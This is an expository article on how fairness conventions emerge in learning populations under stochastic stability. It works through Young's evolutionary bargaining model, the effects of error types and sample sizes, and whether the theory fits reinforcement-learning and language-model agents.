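# Which fairness conventions emerge in populations of learning AI agents, and whether stochastic stability predicts them

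## How a population comes to share a rule for dividing things

A fairness convention is a rule that nearly everyone in a population follows for dividing a benefit between two parties. People follow it because they do better that way as long as the others follow it too. The division need not be equal. Human examples include sharecropping terms and estate agents' commissions, and software agents that bargain with one another repeatedly can also develop such conventions. The theory of stochastic stability predicts which convention a population of error-prone learners will follow most of the time in the very long run.

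When two software agents play the Nash demand game, each names the share it wants of a total of 100. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, both get nothing. When one agent demands 50, the other earns 50 by demanding 50, 49 by demanding 49 and nothing by demanding 51. Its best reply, meaning the demand that earns it the most given what the other agent demands, is therefore 50. A 70–30 split is also self-enforcing. The best reply to 70 is 30 and the best reply to 30 is 70, so neither agent can gain by changing its demand alone. The same is true of 30–70.

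Every exact split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each side's demand is a best reply to the other's. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, gives the example of 43–57. With whole-number demands out of 100, the game has 99 equilibria in which both sides get something. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that when a game has several equilibria, equilibrium theory alone does not predict which one will occur.

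*The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Two strangers who happen to agree on a 43–57 split have reached an equilibrium, but not yet a convention. Farm leases in late twentieth-century Illinois show how strongly conventions can influence contracts. Young reports that over half of the leases gave landlord and tenant fixed shares of the crop, and that over ninety per cent of those used one of three splits: 1/2–1/2, 2/5–3/5 or 1/3–2/3.

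### Four games

The contract game is a stricter version of the demand game. Each player names a complete division, and they earn something only if they name the same one. An agent that asks for 40 when it could have had 50 gets 40 in the demand game but nothing in the contract game.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, then a responder accepts or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with nothing. With 100 tokens at stake, the textbook prediction is an offer of 1, since a responder who cares only about tokens prefers one to none. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent. Generous offers can also be self-enforcing in this game. If responders reject anything below 40, a proposer does best by offering 40, and responders lose nothing by keeping to their rule because they never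 see a lower offer.

In the naming game, two agents do well if they produce the same label, and they have nothing to divide. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli in which pairs of people looked at a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned a reward if the names matched and paid a small penalty otherwise, and no name was better than another.

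The demand, contract and ultimatum games all involve a conflict of interest, because a move from 50–50 to 70–30 gives one side what the other loses. The naming game has no such conflict, so naming experiments can be good evidence of how conventions form and break down, but not of who ends up with the larger share.

### Learning from a record of play

In most of the theory, agents respond to recent behavior rather than work out what an ideally rational bargainer would do. The standard learning rule is called adaptive play. In each period, one member of a population, say buyers, meets one member of another, say sellers. Before choosing, each agent draws a random sample of what the opposite population did in the last *m* periods, treats it as a forecast, and picks the best reply to it.

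Suppose the convention is 50–50 and a buyer has a sample of ten recent demands by sellers, a few of whom have started asking for 70. Demanding 30 earns the buyer 30 from every seller. Demanding 50 earns 50 from sellers who still ask for 50 and nothing from the rest. If the sample contains three 70s, the buyer should still demand 50, which earns 35 on average. With four, the two demands tie, and with five, the buyer does better by asking for 30. A convention breaks down when unusual demands appear in enough samples that yielding becomes the best reply.

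Odd demands come from errors. In this literature, an error is any choice that is not a best reply, whether the agent slipped or was trying something out. With uniform errors, the simplest kind, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε, regardless of how much payoff it loses. Logit errors become exponentially rarer as the payoff lost by making them increases. The agent chooses an action with expected payoff *U* with probability proportional to e^(β*U*), where a larger β means fewer errors. With directed errors, the agent deviates only towards conventions that would give it a higher payoff, so a seller might try 70 but would never try 30.

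The resistance of a move from one convention to another measures how improbable the move is. Under uniform errors, it is the number of errors the move needs. Under logit errors, it depends on how much payoff each error loses, and Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, add up these losses. Ten errors that each lose half a unit of payoff therefore give a lower resistance than a single error that loses seven units.

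A population's settling time is how long it takes to reach its first lasting convention, and its waiting time is how long errors then take to move it out of that convention. In an experiment by Gallo that Young also describes, groups of six people played the demand game as buyers against a computerised seller. The pie was 17 units, so that it could not be split exactly in half. In 11 of 13 trials the buyers settled on a common demand, with an average settling time of 33 rounds. The trials lasted 50 rounds, and waiting times can be many orders of magnitude longer than that.

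### Which convention lasts

To see why, suppose a population has two conventions, A and B. Leaving A takes three errors at about the same time, leaving B takes two, and the error rate is 0.01. The chance of leaving A in any period is then roughly 0.01³, or one in a million, and the chance of leaving B is roughly 0.01², or one in ten thousand. The population therefore alternates between about a million periods at A and about ten thousand at B, so over the long run it is at A about 99% of the time.

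Now cut the error rate to 0.001. The stretches at A and B grow to a billion and a million periods, and A's share rises to 99.9%. As the error rate goes to zero, A's share goes to one and B's to zero. A is stochastically stable and B is not. In the formal definition that Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, gives, μ_ε(*x*) is the long-run share of time that the population spends in state *x* when the error rate is ε, and *x* is stochastically stable if

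lim μ_ε(*x*) > 0 as ε → 0.

Foster and Young (1990) introduced stochastic stability in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. In 1993, two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* turned it into a method for choosing among the equilibria of a game: one by Peyton Young, and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 99% figure. First, a population that starts at B can expect to stay there for ten thousand periods, which for many practical purposes is forever. Second, the calculation counts the errors needed to leave each convention but ignores how many ways those errors can occur. If there were fifty times as many ways to leave A as to leave B, A's share at an error rate of 0.01 would be only two-thirds. A small enough error rate would bring A's share back to 99%, but the theorem describes the limit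 as the error rate approaches zero, and real learners' error rates may not be that low.

With more than two conventions, the comparison must include indirect routes between them. In one contract game, principals and agents choose among three contracts, worth (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) to the two sides, and earn nothing unless they name the same one. When everyone names the first contract, agents get 1. If a fraction *p* of principals name the equal contract by mistake, an agent does better to switch to it once 3*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/4. If those principals instead name the contract that gives agents 5, *p* only has to exceed 1/6. The equal contract is harder to leave, because someone who already gets 3 gains by switching only if 5*p* > 3(1 − *p*), so more than 3/8 of the other side must err.

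The next step is to find, for each convention, the set of moves that leads to it from both of the others and takes the fewest shocks. For the equal contract, the total is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, with a move from one extreme to the other and then to the middle. For either extreme, it is 1/6 + 3/8 = 13/24. The equal contract has the lowest total, so it is stochastically stable. Young, who used the same payoffs to model a choice between sole and joint ownership of property in a marriage, explains that an extreme convention leaves one group so dissatisfied that a few shocks are enough to make it try something else.

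### Three ideas of a fair split

The compromise in that example is obvious, but it is less so when the two sides get different value from what they divide. Suppose two agents share 100 hours of computing time and earn nothing if they fail to agree. Each hour is worth 1 to agent A and 2 to agent B, but B has only 60 hours of work to do. A could therefore gain at most 100, and B at most 120. Economists have three standard rules for choosing a split, and each gives a different result here.

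| Solution | Hours to A | Hours to B | Gain to A | Gain to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 75 |
| Egalitarian | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, in this case 50 × 100 = 5,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient division that gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Here that fraction is 62.5%, so A gains 62.5 out of a possible 100 and B gains 75 out of a possible 120. The egalitarian solution is the efficient division that gives both sides equal gains. B's shortage of work affects only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If B could use all 100 hours, its largest possible gain would be 200, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give each side 50 hours, as the Nash solution does.

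When two agents split 100 units of money and value them alike, all three solutions recommend 50–50, so a population that settles on equal shares is no evidence for one solution over another. Only an asymmetric problem can separate them, and the result then depends on the details of the model. Young proved in 1993 that the Nash solution is stochastically stable when two populations play the demand game and base their demands on remembered past play. *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin* (Hwang and Newton, 2014) showed that in contract games, changing only the kind of error agents make can change which solution is selected.

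### What "adaptive" means for an AI agent

In adaptive play, agents have a short memory and can do simple arithmetic. AI agents adapt in other ways, so the theory may not apply to them.

A reinforcement learner keeps a stored value for each action and adjusts it in the light of reward. In the simplest version, after taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, the agent updates

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α(*r* − *Q*(*a*)),

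where α is the learning rate. If a demand of 50 has a stored value of 40 and now earns 50, a learning rate of 0.1 lifts the value to 41. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest value and now and then explores another, and this exploration plays the part of errors. Such an agent need never see what the other side demanded. An early rule in the same spirit, in *emergence of social conventions*, has agents select the strategy with the highest cumulative reward, and in a certain class of games it guarantees that they eventually reach a convention.

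Multiple equilibria are also a problem for more elaborate learners. In Nash-Q learning, agents treat their stored values as the payoffs of a game and update towards an equilibrium of that game. When there are several equilibria, agents may pick different ones, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that their values can then diverge.

A language-model agent usually adapts through the record of past play in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed from round to round. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the naming game. Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices, whether they matched, and the agent's score for each of its last five interactions. The models were told to consider this history but not how to use it. *Network topology shapes consensus and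 vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reduces such an agent to a table of choice probabilities, with an entry for every possible state of its memory.

This resembles adaptive play, since both rules turn a short record into a choice. But the model's most probable choice may not be a best reply, and its other choices may not follow the pattern of uniform or logit errors. Some models may make no errors once every round they remember has been a success. A population of such agents would never leave the first convention it reached, and stochastic stability, which depends on errors, could not predict which convention that would be.

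The same four questions apply whether the agents learn from reward or from a prompt. Which convention wins, and does stochastic stability predict it? How many rounds does the population take to settle? How much does the outcome depend on history? (Under the same rules, Gallo's buyers settled on anything from 9 to 14 units out of 17.) And what happens when a population contains different models, learners with different memories, or a committed minority that always makes the same choice?

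## Two populations that bargain from memory

The standard result on how learning populations divide things comes from *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (Young, *Journal of Economic Theory*, 1993). The bargainers in this model don't know what a share is worth to the other side, but most of the time they follow a division very close to the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash derived for fully rational bargainers.

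### The model

In each period, a random buyer and a random seller play the demand game over a pie of size 1. Demands are multiples of δ, so with δ = 0.1 an agent can ask for 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A buyer values a share *x* at *u*(*x*), and a seller values a share *y* at *v*(*y*). Getting nothing is worth zero, a larger share is always worth more, and each extra slice is worth no more than the one before it.

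Buyers and sellers learn by adaptive play from a public record of the last *m* periods, and their errors are uniform. The buyer samples *a* past demands by sellers, and the seller samples *b* past demands by buyers, where *a* and *b* may differ.

If nobody errs, any exact split becomes permanent once it fills the record. For example, if every entry has a buyer asking for 0.7 and a seller asking for 0.3, every possible sample leads to the same two demands again. Young proved that a population without errors is certain to end up at one of these splits, wherever it starts, as long as neither side samples more than half of the record.

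Without that last condition, the population can fail to settle. Suppose both sides always see the whole of the last ten plays, and in all ten both sides asked for 0.4. Both now ask for 0.6 and get nothing. They keep asking for 0.6 until the record contains four such demands, when 0.4 becomes the better choice for both. Because they always see equivalent records, they change their demands together, and one side never asks for 0.4 while the other asks for 0.6. Partial samples let one side change its demand while the other keeps its own.

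### What it takes to give up one step

Some conventions are easier for errors to break than others. Take one that gives buyers *x* and sellers 1 − *x*, and suppose some sellers ask for 1 − *x* + δ by mistake. A buyer finds these greedy demands in a fraction *p* of its sample. If it holds out for *x*, it gets *x* only from the other sellers. If it gives up one step and asks for *x* − δ, it gets that from everybody. Giving up the step is at least as good once

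*u*(*x* − δ) ≥ (1 − *p*)*u*(*x*),

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*x* − δ)] / *u*(*x*) ≈ δ*u*′(*x*)/*u*(*x*),

where *u*′ is the slope of *u*. The critical fraction is the value of the step as a proportion of the value of everything the buyer stands to lose. For sellers, by the same reasoning, it is about δ*v*′(1 − *x*)/*v*(1 − *x*).

This explains why very unequal conventions are fragile. A buyer who gets 0.9 and holds out risks losing 0.9 to avoid giving up 0.1, so relatively few greedy sellers can make it back down. It takes more of them to move a buyer who gets 0.2, because that buyer risks only 0.2 to keep the same 0.1.

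Multiplying each fraction by the sample size gives the number of errors needed, which is *a*δ*u*′(*x*)/*u*(*x*) to move the buyers and *b*δ*v*′(1 − *x*)/*v*(1 − *x*) to move the sellers. The smaller of the two, rounded up, is the number of errors it takes to leave the convention. *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability* (Sawa, 2021) counts the errors for equal samples and shows that jumps of two or more steps take more errors than a single step. A seller who asks for two steps too much asks the buyer for a bigger sacrifice, so the buyer needs more evidence before it agrees.

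Once the record contains enough errors, the two sides can complete the move to a new convention without any more, in a sequence that Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario (2024) describe in *Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits*. The side that saw the errors can keep drawing samples that contain them, because the record is at least twice as long as a sample, and it responds by demanding less. These lower demands accumulate until the side that made the errors draws a sample in which they are common enough that asking for more, which it first did by mistake, becomes its best reply and part of the new convention.

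As in the three-contract example, the stochastically stable convention is the one with the lowest total, counted over the easiest set of moves that leads to it from all the others. Any such set includes an exit from every other convention, so its total can't be lower than that of their easiest exits combined. The convention that is hardest to leave can be reached using only those easiest exits. If buyers get less than they do in that convention, the sellers yield first and the buyers' share rises, and if buyers get more, the buyers yield first and their share falls. Its total therefore includes only the easiest exit from each other convention and leaves out its own, which is the hardest of all. No other convention can have a lower total, so this one is stochastically stable.

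As *x* rises, buyers become easier to move and sellers become harder. The smaller of the two numbers is therefore largest where they are equal:

*a* · *u*′(*x*)/*u*(*x*) = *b* · *v*′(1 − *x*)/*v*(1 − *x*).

The step size δ has cancelled out. This equation is also the condition for the maximum of *a* log *u*(*x*) + *b* log *v*(1 − *x*), and so for the maximum of

*u*(*x*)^*a* · *v*(1 − *x*)^*b*.

With equal samples, this amounts to maximising the product *u*(*x*)*v*(1 − *x*), which gives the Nash bargaining solution. With unequal samples, it gives a weighted version, the asymmetric Nash solution. The agents don't compute this product or aim at a compromise. The product appears because each side's willingness to hold out depends on a proportional loss, and balancing proportional losses is equivalent to maximising a product.

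### An example with a cautious seller

Suppose a buyer's utility from a share *x* of the pie is *u*(*x*) = *x*, and a seller's utility from a share *y* is *v*(*y*) = √*y*. Sellers are therefore risk-averse, and value a guaranteed quarter of the pie as much as an even chance of getting all of it or nothing. Both sides draw samples of 100, and demands come in steps of 0.1.

| Buyer's share | Seller's share | Errors before buyers yield | Errors before sellers yield | Errors needed to leave |
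|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 25 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 13 | 30 | 13 |

At 0.6, the sellers give way more easily than the buyers. They lower their demand from 0.4 to 0.3 once greedy demands exceed 1 − √(0.3/0.4), or 13.4%, of their sample. At 0.7, the buyers give way more easily, at 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%. The 0.7 convention is slightly harder to leave, so it is the stochastically stable one. Overly modest demands are less likely than greedy ones to upset it. A seller would gain by asking for 0.9 instead of 0.3 only if at least 58 of the 100 buyers in its sample had asked for just 0.1.

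With finer steps, the convention that is hardest to leave approaches the share that maximises *x*√(1 − *x*). This is *x* = 2/3, where 1/*x* = 1/(2(1 − *x*)). With steps of 0.01, the hardest convention to leave is 0.67, which is already close to the limit. Because the sellers are cautious, they get a third less than they would from an even split, even though no buyer knows they are cautious.

But the difference between 14 errors and 15 is small, and it shrinks as the steps get finer. With steps of 0.01, leaving 0.66 takes greedy demands in 1.48% of a sample, and leaving 0.67 takes them in 1.49%. In a sample of 1,000, both round up to 15 errors. It takes samples of around 10,000 to separate them, at 149 and 150 errors. Sawa's numerical example also uses steps of 0.01 and samples of 10,000. Young's theorem lets the error rate go to zero and assumes samples large enough for such differences to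 count, which on a fine grid means very large samples.

A count of errors also leaves out how unlikely an agent is to sample them all. If the record holds 400 plays and exactly 15 of them are greedy, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes all 15 is less than one in a billion. That chance stays fixed as ε goes to zero, so it has no effect on the limit, but it could matter a great deal at an error rate that a real system might have.

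### When one side sees more

Doubling both samples doubles the number of errors needed to leave any division and leaves the stable division unchanged, but doubling only one sample changes it. If buyers and sellers both value shares at face value, equal samples lead to 50–50. If buyers instead sample 200 past demands while sellers still sample 100, it takes 40 errors to move the buyers from 50–50 but only 20 to move the sellers. The stable division shifts until the buyers have so much to lose that they are as easy to move as the sellers, which happens at *x* = 2/3. In general, when both sides value shares at face value, buyers who sample *a* past demands get *a*/(*a* + *b*) against sellers who sample *b*.

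In the cautious-seller example, buyers who sample twice as much as sellers get 0.8 instead of 2/3. If sellers sample twice as much as buyers, the product to maximise is *x*(1 − *x*) and the division is 50–50, because the sellers' extra information exactly offsets their caution.

In the model, a better-informed agent gains because a few unusual demands make up a smaller part of what it sees, so it is less likely to overreact to them, not because it knows more about what the other side will do. Patience can have a similar effect. In *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, Robles (2003) adds impatience to a version of Young's model and finds that each agent's discount factor, the weight it gives to later payoffs, also acts as a bargaining weight.

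Young's model also allows agents within a population to differ, and the agents who are easiest to persuade then determine the terms for their whole side. Suppose most buyers sample 200 past demands but a few sample only 50. Sellers' errors need to persuade only those few to concede. If chance then selects those buyers several times in a row, their concessions fill the record and sellers begin to expect concessions from all buyers. The better-informed majority then concedes too, because buyers who hold out get nothing once all the sellers have raised their demands.

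All of this assumes a fine grid of possible demands. Bilancini and colleagues study agents who can demand only half, a fixed larger share or a fixed smaller one, as when they are dividing a few cars or paintings. They find that if the unequal divisions are unequal enough, 50–50 is stable even when one side samples more. Below that threshold, the stable convention favours the side with the larger sample.

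Suppose, for example, that both sides value shares at face value, and that one side uses samples of 100 and the other samples of 200. If the possible shares are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, reaching the 40–60 split that favours the side with the larger sample takes a total of 37 errors, and reaching 50–50 takes 51, so the unequal split is stable. If the possible shares are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the totals are 98 for the corresponding 20–80 split and 63 for 50–50, so the equal split is stable. Moving from 50–50 to 20–80 takes many errors because the side with the smaller sample would have to give up 60% of its share in a single step.

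Young's formula, applied directly to the second case, gives the wrong answer. The weighted product is 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128 at the unequal split and 0.5³ = 0.125 at the equal one, so the formula slightly favours 20–80. Bilancini and colleagues show that this problem is general, because the stable convention and the division with the largest product change at different thresholds. The formula describes a population that can move between divisions in small steps, which isn't possible with only three options.

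### Agents that take both roles

So far, each agent has been either always a buyer or always a seller. Young showed that if the populations mix, so that an agent who buys today may sell tomorrow, the stable division becomes 50–50, even if the agents differ in caution and in how much they sample.

This is because the agents who are easiest to move are now on both sides. In the cautious-seller example, the division that gave buyers 0.7 was hard to leave because buyers didn't have the sellers' square-root valuation. If some buyers are cautious too, one who gets 0.7 will settle for 0.6 once greedy demands exceed 1 − √(0.6/0.7), or 7.4% of its sample, which takes eight errors instead of 15. Moving a cautious agent on either side away from 50–50 takes 11 errors, more than any other division now requires.

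The same argument works for any mixture of agents in which every type can appear on either side. A weak type gives neither side an advantage, because both sides have it. The same factors determine how easily the weakest buyer gives way at *x* and how easily the weakest seller gives way at 1 − *x*, and the two give way equally easily only when *x* is one half.

As the error rate approaches zero, a small chance of swapping roles has the same effect as complete mixing, because stochastic stability counts only errors, not other rare events. At moderate error rates, the amount of mixing matters. After the eight errors, the cautious buyers must ask for 0.6 often enough to persuade a seller to raise its demand from 0.3 to 0.4. Even a seller who takes shares at face value needs to see 0.6 in 75 of the 100 demands it samples. If cautious agents buy in only one period out of a hundred, and errors are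 about equally rare, it is far more likely that 15 sellers will err and move the ordinary buyers directly. A population with a little mixing and a moderate error rate would then behave much as if the roles were fixed, so the 50–50 result is most convincing where agents swap roles all the time.

### Bargainers with other habits

Young's agents take their payoffs at face value, get exactly what they ask for and expect the other side to keep behaving as it has. Other authors have changed each of these features.

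Sawa gives the bargainers a fallback and makes them loss-averse, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Each agent can take a sure payment *r* or enter the demand game. An agent that enters compares the result with the payment it gave up, so failing to agree feels like losing *r*. The calculation of how many errors it takes to make an agent yield now divides the value of the step by *u*(*x*) − *u*(0) instead of *u*(*x*). Because *u*(0) is negative, the denominator is larger and the agent yields sooner. The stable division maximises the product of *u*(*x*) − *u*(0) for one side and the equivalent for the other.

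A second effect works in the opposite direction. People are most sensitive to changes close to their reference point, so an agent whose share is only just above *r* fights hard over each step. Which effect wins depends on how good the fallback is. In Sawa's example the agents have square-root valuations, losses count 1.2 times as much as gains, and only the first agent has a fallback. With a fallback worth half the pie, that agent gets about 0.6. With one worth 0.295, it gets half. With one worth 0.1, it gets less than half, although its opponent has no fallback at all. (Sawa puts the share at about 0.42; solving the formula gives 0.44.)

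Tversky and Kahneman estimated from experiments with people that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. With their values, any fallback worth up to 0.4994 of the pie leaves its owner with less than half, so the disadvantage covers nearly the whole range. This contradicts the usual advice that a good alternative strengthens one's bargaining position. The result depends on the agent treating the alternative as something it has already lost, which an agent that cares only about its total payment would not do.

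In Young's model, nobody gets what is left over when the two demands add up to less than the whole. In Agastya's (1994) *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*, each side recovers a fixed fraction of the remainder, θ for buyers and φ for sellers, on top of what it asked for. The stable division is close to the asymmetric Nash solution with weights 1 − θ and 1 − φ. A side that recovers a larger fraction therefore ends up with less in the long run, even though it does better in any encounter where both sides ask for too little.

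Suppose buyers recover half of any remainder, sellers recover none of it, and the convention is 50–50. A buyer who lowers its demand from 0.5 to 0.4 gets 0.45 when the seller asks for 0.5. It loses only 0.05 by conceding, instead of the 0.1 it would lose if it recovered nothing, so it concedes more readily. In a sample of 100 seller demands, 12 greedy ones are enough to persuade it, instead of 20. If both sides value shares at face value, the weights are 1/2 and 1, and the buyers' share falls from a half to a third. Although the incentive to concede is clear, Agastya proves the result only for agents whose errors are never more than one step away from a best reply, which is narrower than Young's assumption that an error can be any demand.

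Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some agents think one step further. A clever buyer predicts how sellers will reply to buyers' past play and chooses its best reply to that prediction, rather than to sellers' past play. They find that thinking ahead helps in some cases, but if all agents are equally well informed about past play, the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome.

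Counting errors suggests that cleverness makes up for having little information, here by making buyers too optimistic. Suppose buyers sample 50 demands and sellers sample 100, and both value shares at face value. Ordinary buyers then get only a third of the pie. When buyers get 0.4 and sellers 0.6, with steps of 0.1, sellers yield after 17 buyers have asked for too much. A clever buyer who samples only 50 of the buyers' demands expects sellers to yield after nine. It starts asking for 0.5 before sellers are ready to accept, other clever buyers do the same, and soon there are enough demands for 0.5 on record to convince the sellers. With fine steps, this raises the buyers' share from a third to a half. If buyers sample as much as sellers, they don't expect sellers to yield earlier than they actually do, so cleverness gains them nothing.

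The Nash product also predicts the stable divisions when there are more than two parties. In *An Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Agastya, 1994), three or more parties produce something together, and each demands a wage while knowing nothing about the others' preferences. Some subgroups could produce something on their own, so the lasting divisions are those that no subgroup could improve on by leaving, which economists call the core. As the steps become small, the stable divisions approach the one that maximises the product of everyone's utilities within the core. This proof also allows only small errors.

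### Which AI populations fit the model

Someone could program a population of software agents to meet Young's assumptions exactly. The agents would need a shared record, random samples from it and a rule for choosing the best reply. The model would then predict a division from the valuations and sample sizes alone. Agents that maximise expected reward value a share in proportion to its size, so with equal samples they should settle near 50–50, and an agent that samples twice as much of the record as its opponents should get two thirds.

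Learning agents that weren't built to match the model differ from it in several ways, of which memory is probably the most serious. The language models in the naming-game experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues saw their last five interactions. If the buyers and cautious sellers in the worked example drew samples of five, one error would be enough to start a move in either direction from 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. Counting errors could then no longer separate these conventions or single out the Nash solution. The model also requires agents to sample at most half of the record, whereas these agents use all five interactions they remember. Because each agent remembers different interactions, the population may still avoid the lockstep that traps agents with identical records, but Young's proof doesn't cover this case.

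A reinforcement learner has no sample, but its learning rate has a similar effect to sample size. Suppose a buyer's stored values for demanding 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.7 and 0.6. It switches to demanding 0.6 after two failures in a row if its learning rate is 0.1, but only after 16 if the rate is 0.01. By analogy with sample size, the slower learner should get the larger share. The analogy is loose, though, because a buyer that seldom demands 0.6 may have a badly outdated estimate of what that demand earns.

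If language models consider only round demands such as 50, 60 and 70, the relevant theory is the one for a few possible splits, and finding the stable division requires counting errors for that particular set of options. If buyers and sellers are also copies of the same model, with the same memory and instructions, the two sides are equally easy to move and the theory predicts a 50–50 split. Giving buyers and sellers different models, or only different lengths of history, removes that symmetry.

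Young's agents err independently, so 15 errors at a rate of 1% are far less likely than 14. Copies of one language model that read similar prompts may all make the same odd choice at once, and then 15 errors could be almost as likely as one. Young's model also makes every wrong demand equally likely. At 70–30, a seller who asks for 0.4 by mistake gets nothing, while one who asks for 0.2 loses only a third of its usual share. If agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more, counting errors no longer measures how hard a convention is to leave.

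## The same bargainers with different kinds of error

In the contract game, an agent that departs from a settled convention earns nothing, whichever other contract it names, so it loses exactly its current payoff. This makes the game convenient for varying the errors while holding everything else fixed, as Hwang and Newton did. In their model, members of two equal-sized populations usually choose the best reply to the other population's current behavior. Errors are either uniform or logit, and either directed or undirected. With undirected errors, an agent may name any contract by mistake.

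Each combination selects a different division. The table also shows the result for the earlier problem of dividing 100 hours of computing time, in which an hour is worth 1 to agent A and 2 to agent B, and B has only 60 hours of work.

| | Undirected errors | Directed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Kalai–Smorodinsky (62.5 hours to A) | Nash (50 hours to A) |
| Logit | Logit bargaining solution (62.0 hours to A) | Egalitarian (66.7 hours to A) |

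Young proved the first result in 1998, and Naidu, Hwang and Bowles proved the Nash result in 2010. The two logit results were new. Hwang, Lim and colleagues kept all four results in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (2018), added an experiment, and gave the fourth solution its present name. In 2014 it was called Q4, after its quadrant of the table. All four results assume large populations and closely spaced contracts.

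### What upsets each convention

Suppose everyone names the contract that gives each side 50 hours, so that A-agents gain 50 and B-agents gain 100. With undirected uniform errors, the mistake by B-agents that most easily draws A-agents away is naming the contract that gives A all 100 hours. If a fraction *p* of B-agents do this, an A-agent does better to name that contract too when 100*p* > 50(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3. The mistake by A-agents that most easily draws B-agents away is offering B all the hours it can use, which are worth 120. Because B-agents already get 100, they switch only if more than 45% of A-agents make this mistake. The convention is therefore easier to upset through errors by B-agents, since just over a third of them need to err.

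A side that gains *y* under the current convention and could gain at most *M* switches when a fraction *y*/(*y* + *M*) of the other side errs. The closer *y* is to *M*, the larger this fraction. The convention that is hardest to leave gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum, which is the definition of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Here A gets 62.5 hours, and about 38% of either side must err before the other side switches.

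The mistakes that matter most in this calculation are strange, because B-agents break up the 50–50 convention by offering A everything and would get nothing if A accepted. Directed errors rule this out. The demand A-agents would now most readily accept is for one hour more, which leaves them with 49 instead of 50. They accept once the fraction *p* of B-agents making this demand satisfies 49*p* > 50(1 − *p*), or *p* > 50.5%. If A-agents ask for one hour more, B-agents would get 98 instead of 100, and the critical fraction is again 50.5%. Each side weighs losing one hour against losing everything, as in Young's model of the demand game, and the two sides' critical fractions again balance at the Nash solution.

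That balance is delicate. With 1,000 agents on each side, it takes 506 errors to leave the 50–50 convention and 505 to leave the one that gives A 62 hours. Under directed errors, the population leaves any convention once about half of one side errs, so the number of errors needed barely differs between conventions.

With logit errors, resistance depends on the payoff lost in each error as well as the number of errors. When A-agents gain 50 and B-agents gain 100, an error by an A-agent loses 50 and is exponentially more likely than an error by a B-agent. About half of the A-agents must err to upset the convention, so the resistance is roughly 25 for each member of the population. Resistance rises with the payoff of the poorer side and is highest where both sides gain 66.7, at about 33 per member. That is about a third higher than 25, a difference much more likely to show in a population's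 behavior than a difference of one error in a thousand.

This route to equality requires the two sides to be equal in number, but not otherwise alike. If there were twice as many A-agents as B-agents, twice as many A-agents would have to err before B-agents changed their reply. By the same calculation, A-agents would then gain only half as much as B-agents, getting 50 hours instead of 66.7.

### Making an error and responding to one

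With undirected logit errors, two effects compete. Agents who gain little err often, because they have little to lose. Agents who gain little compared with their maximum are also quick to respond when the other side errs. Hwang and Newton separate these effects with a small game in which the sides choose among four contracts, worth (7, 5), (6, 6), (5, 7) and (0, 10). The last can't be a convention, because the first side gets nothing from it and has no reason to keep naming it, but its payoff of 10 can draw the second side away from the other contracts.

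Suppose first that each side is a single agent that makes logit errors. One error is then enough to change the other agent's best reply, so only the payoff lost by erring matters. The second agent loses 5 by erring at (7, 5), as does the first agent at (5, 7). At (6, 6) the smallest loss is 6, so this convention is stochastically stable.

With ten agents on each side and uniform errors, every error is equally likely, so stability depends on how many errors it takes to provoke a response. If *k* agents on the first side name the fourth contract, an agent on the second side earns *k* on average by joining them. At (7, 5) it would otherwise earn 5(10 − *k*)/10, so four errors are enough. Four are also enough at (6, 6), but (5, 7) takes five. The chance of earning 10 draws the second side away after fewer errors when its current convention pays it less, so the stable convention is (5, 7), which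 pays it the most of the three.

The last case again has ten agents on each side, but the errors are logit. Starting from (7, 5), three agents on the first side name the fourth contract by mistake, each losing 7 in expected payoff. An agent on the second side now expects 3.5 from the convention and 3 from the fourth contract, so it loses only 0.5 by making an error. If all ten make that error, the first side earns nothing from any contract and may move to any of them. The total resistance is 3 × 7 + 10 × 0.5 = 26, compared with 28 if a fourth agent on the first side erred instead.

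| Convention | One agent per side, logit: cheapest error | Ten per side, uniform: errors needed | Ten per side, logit: resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 5) | 5 | 4 | 26 |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| (5, 7) | 5 | 5 | 22 |

(Hwang and Newton give 25 for the last entry, by a route on which only the first side errs. If four agents on the first side err and then all ten on the second, the total is 20 + 2 = 22. Their conclusion is the same either way.)

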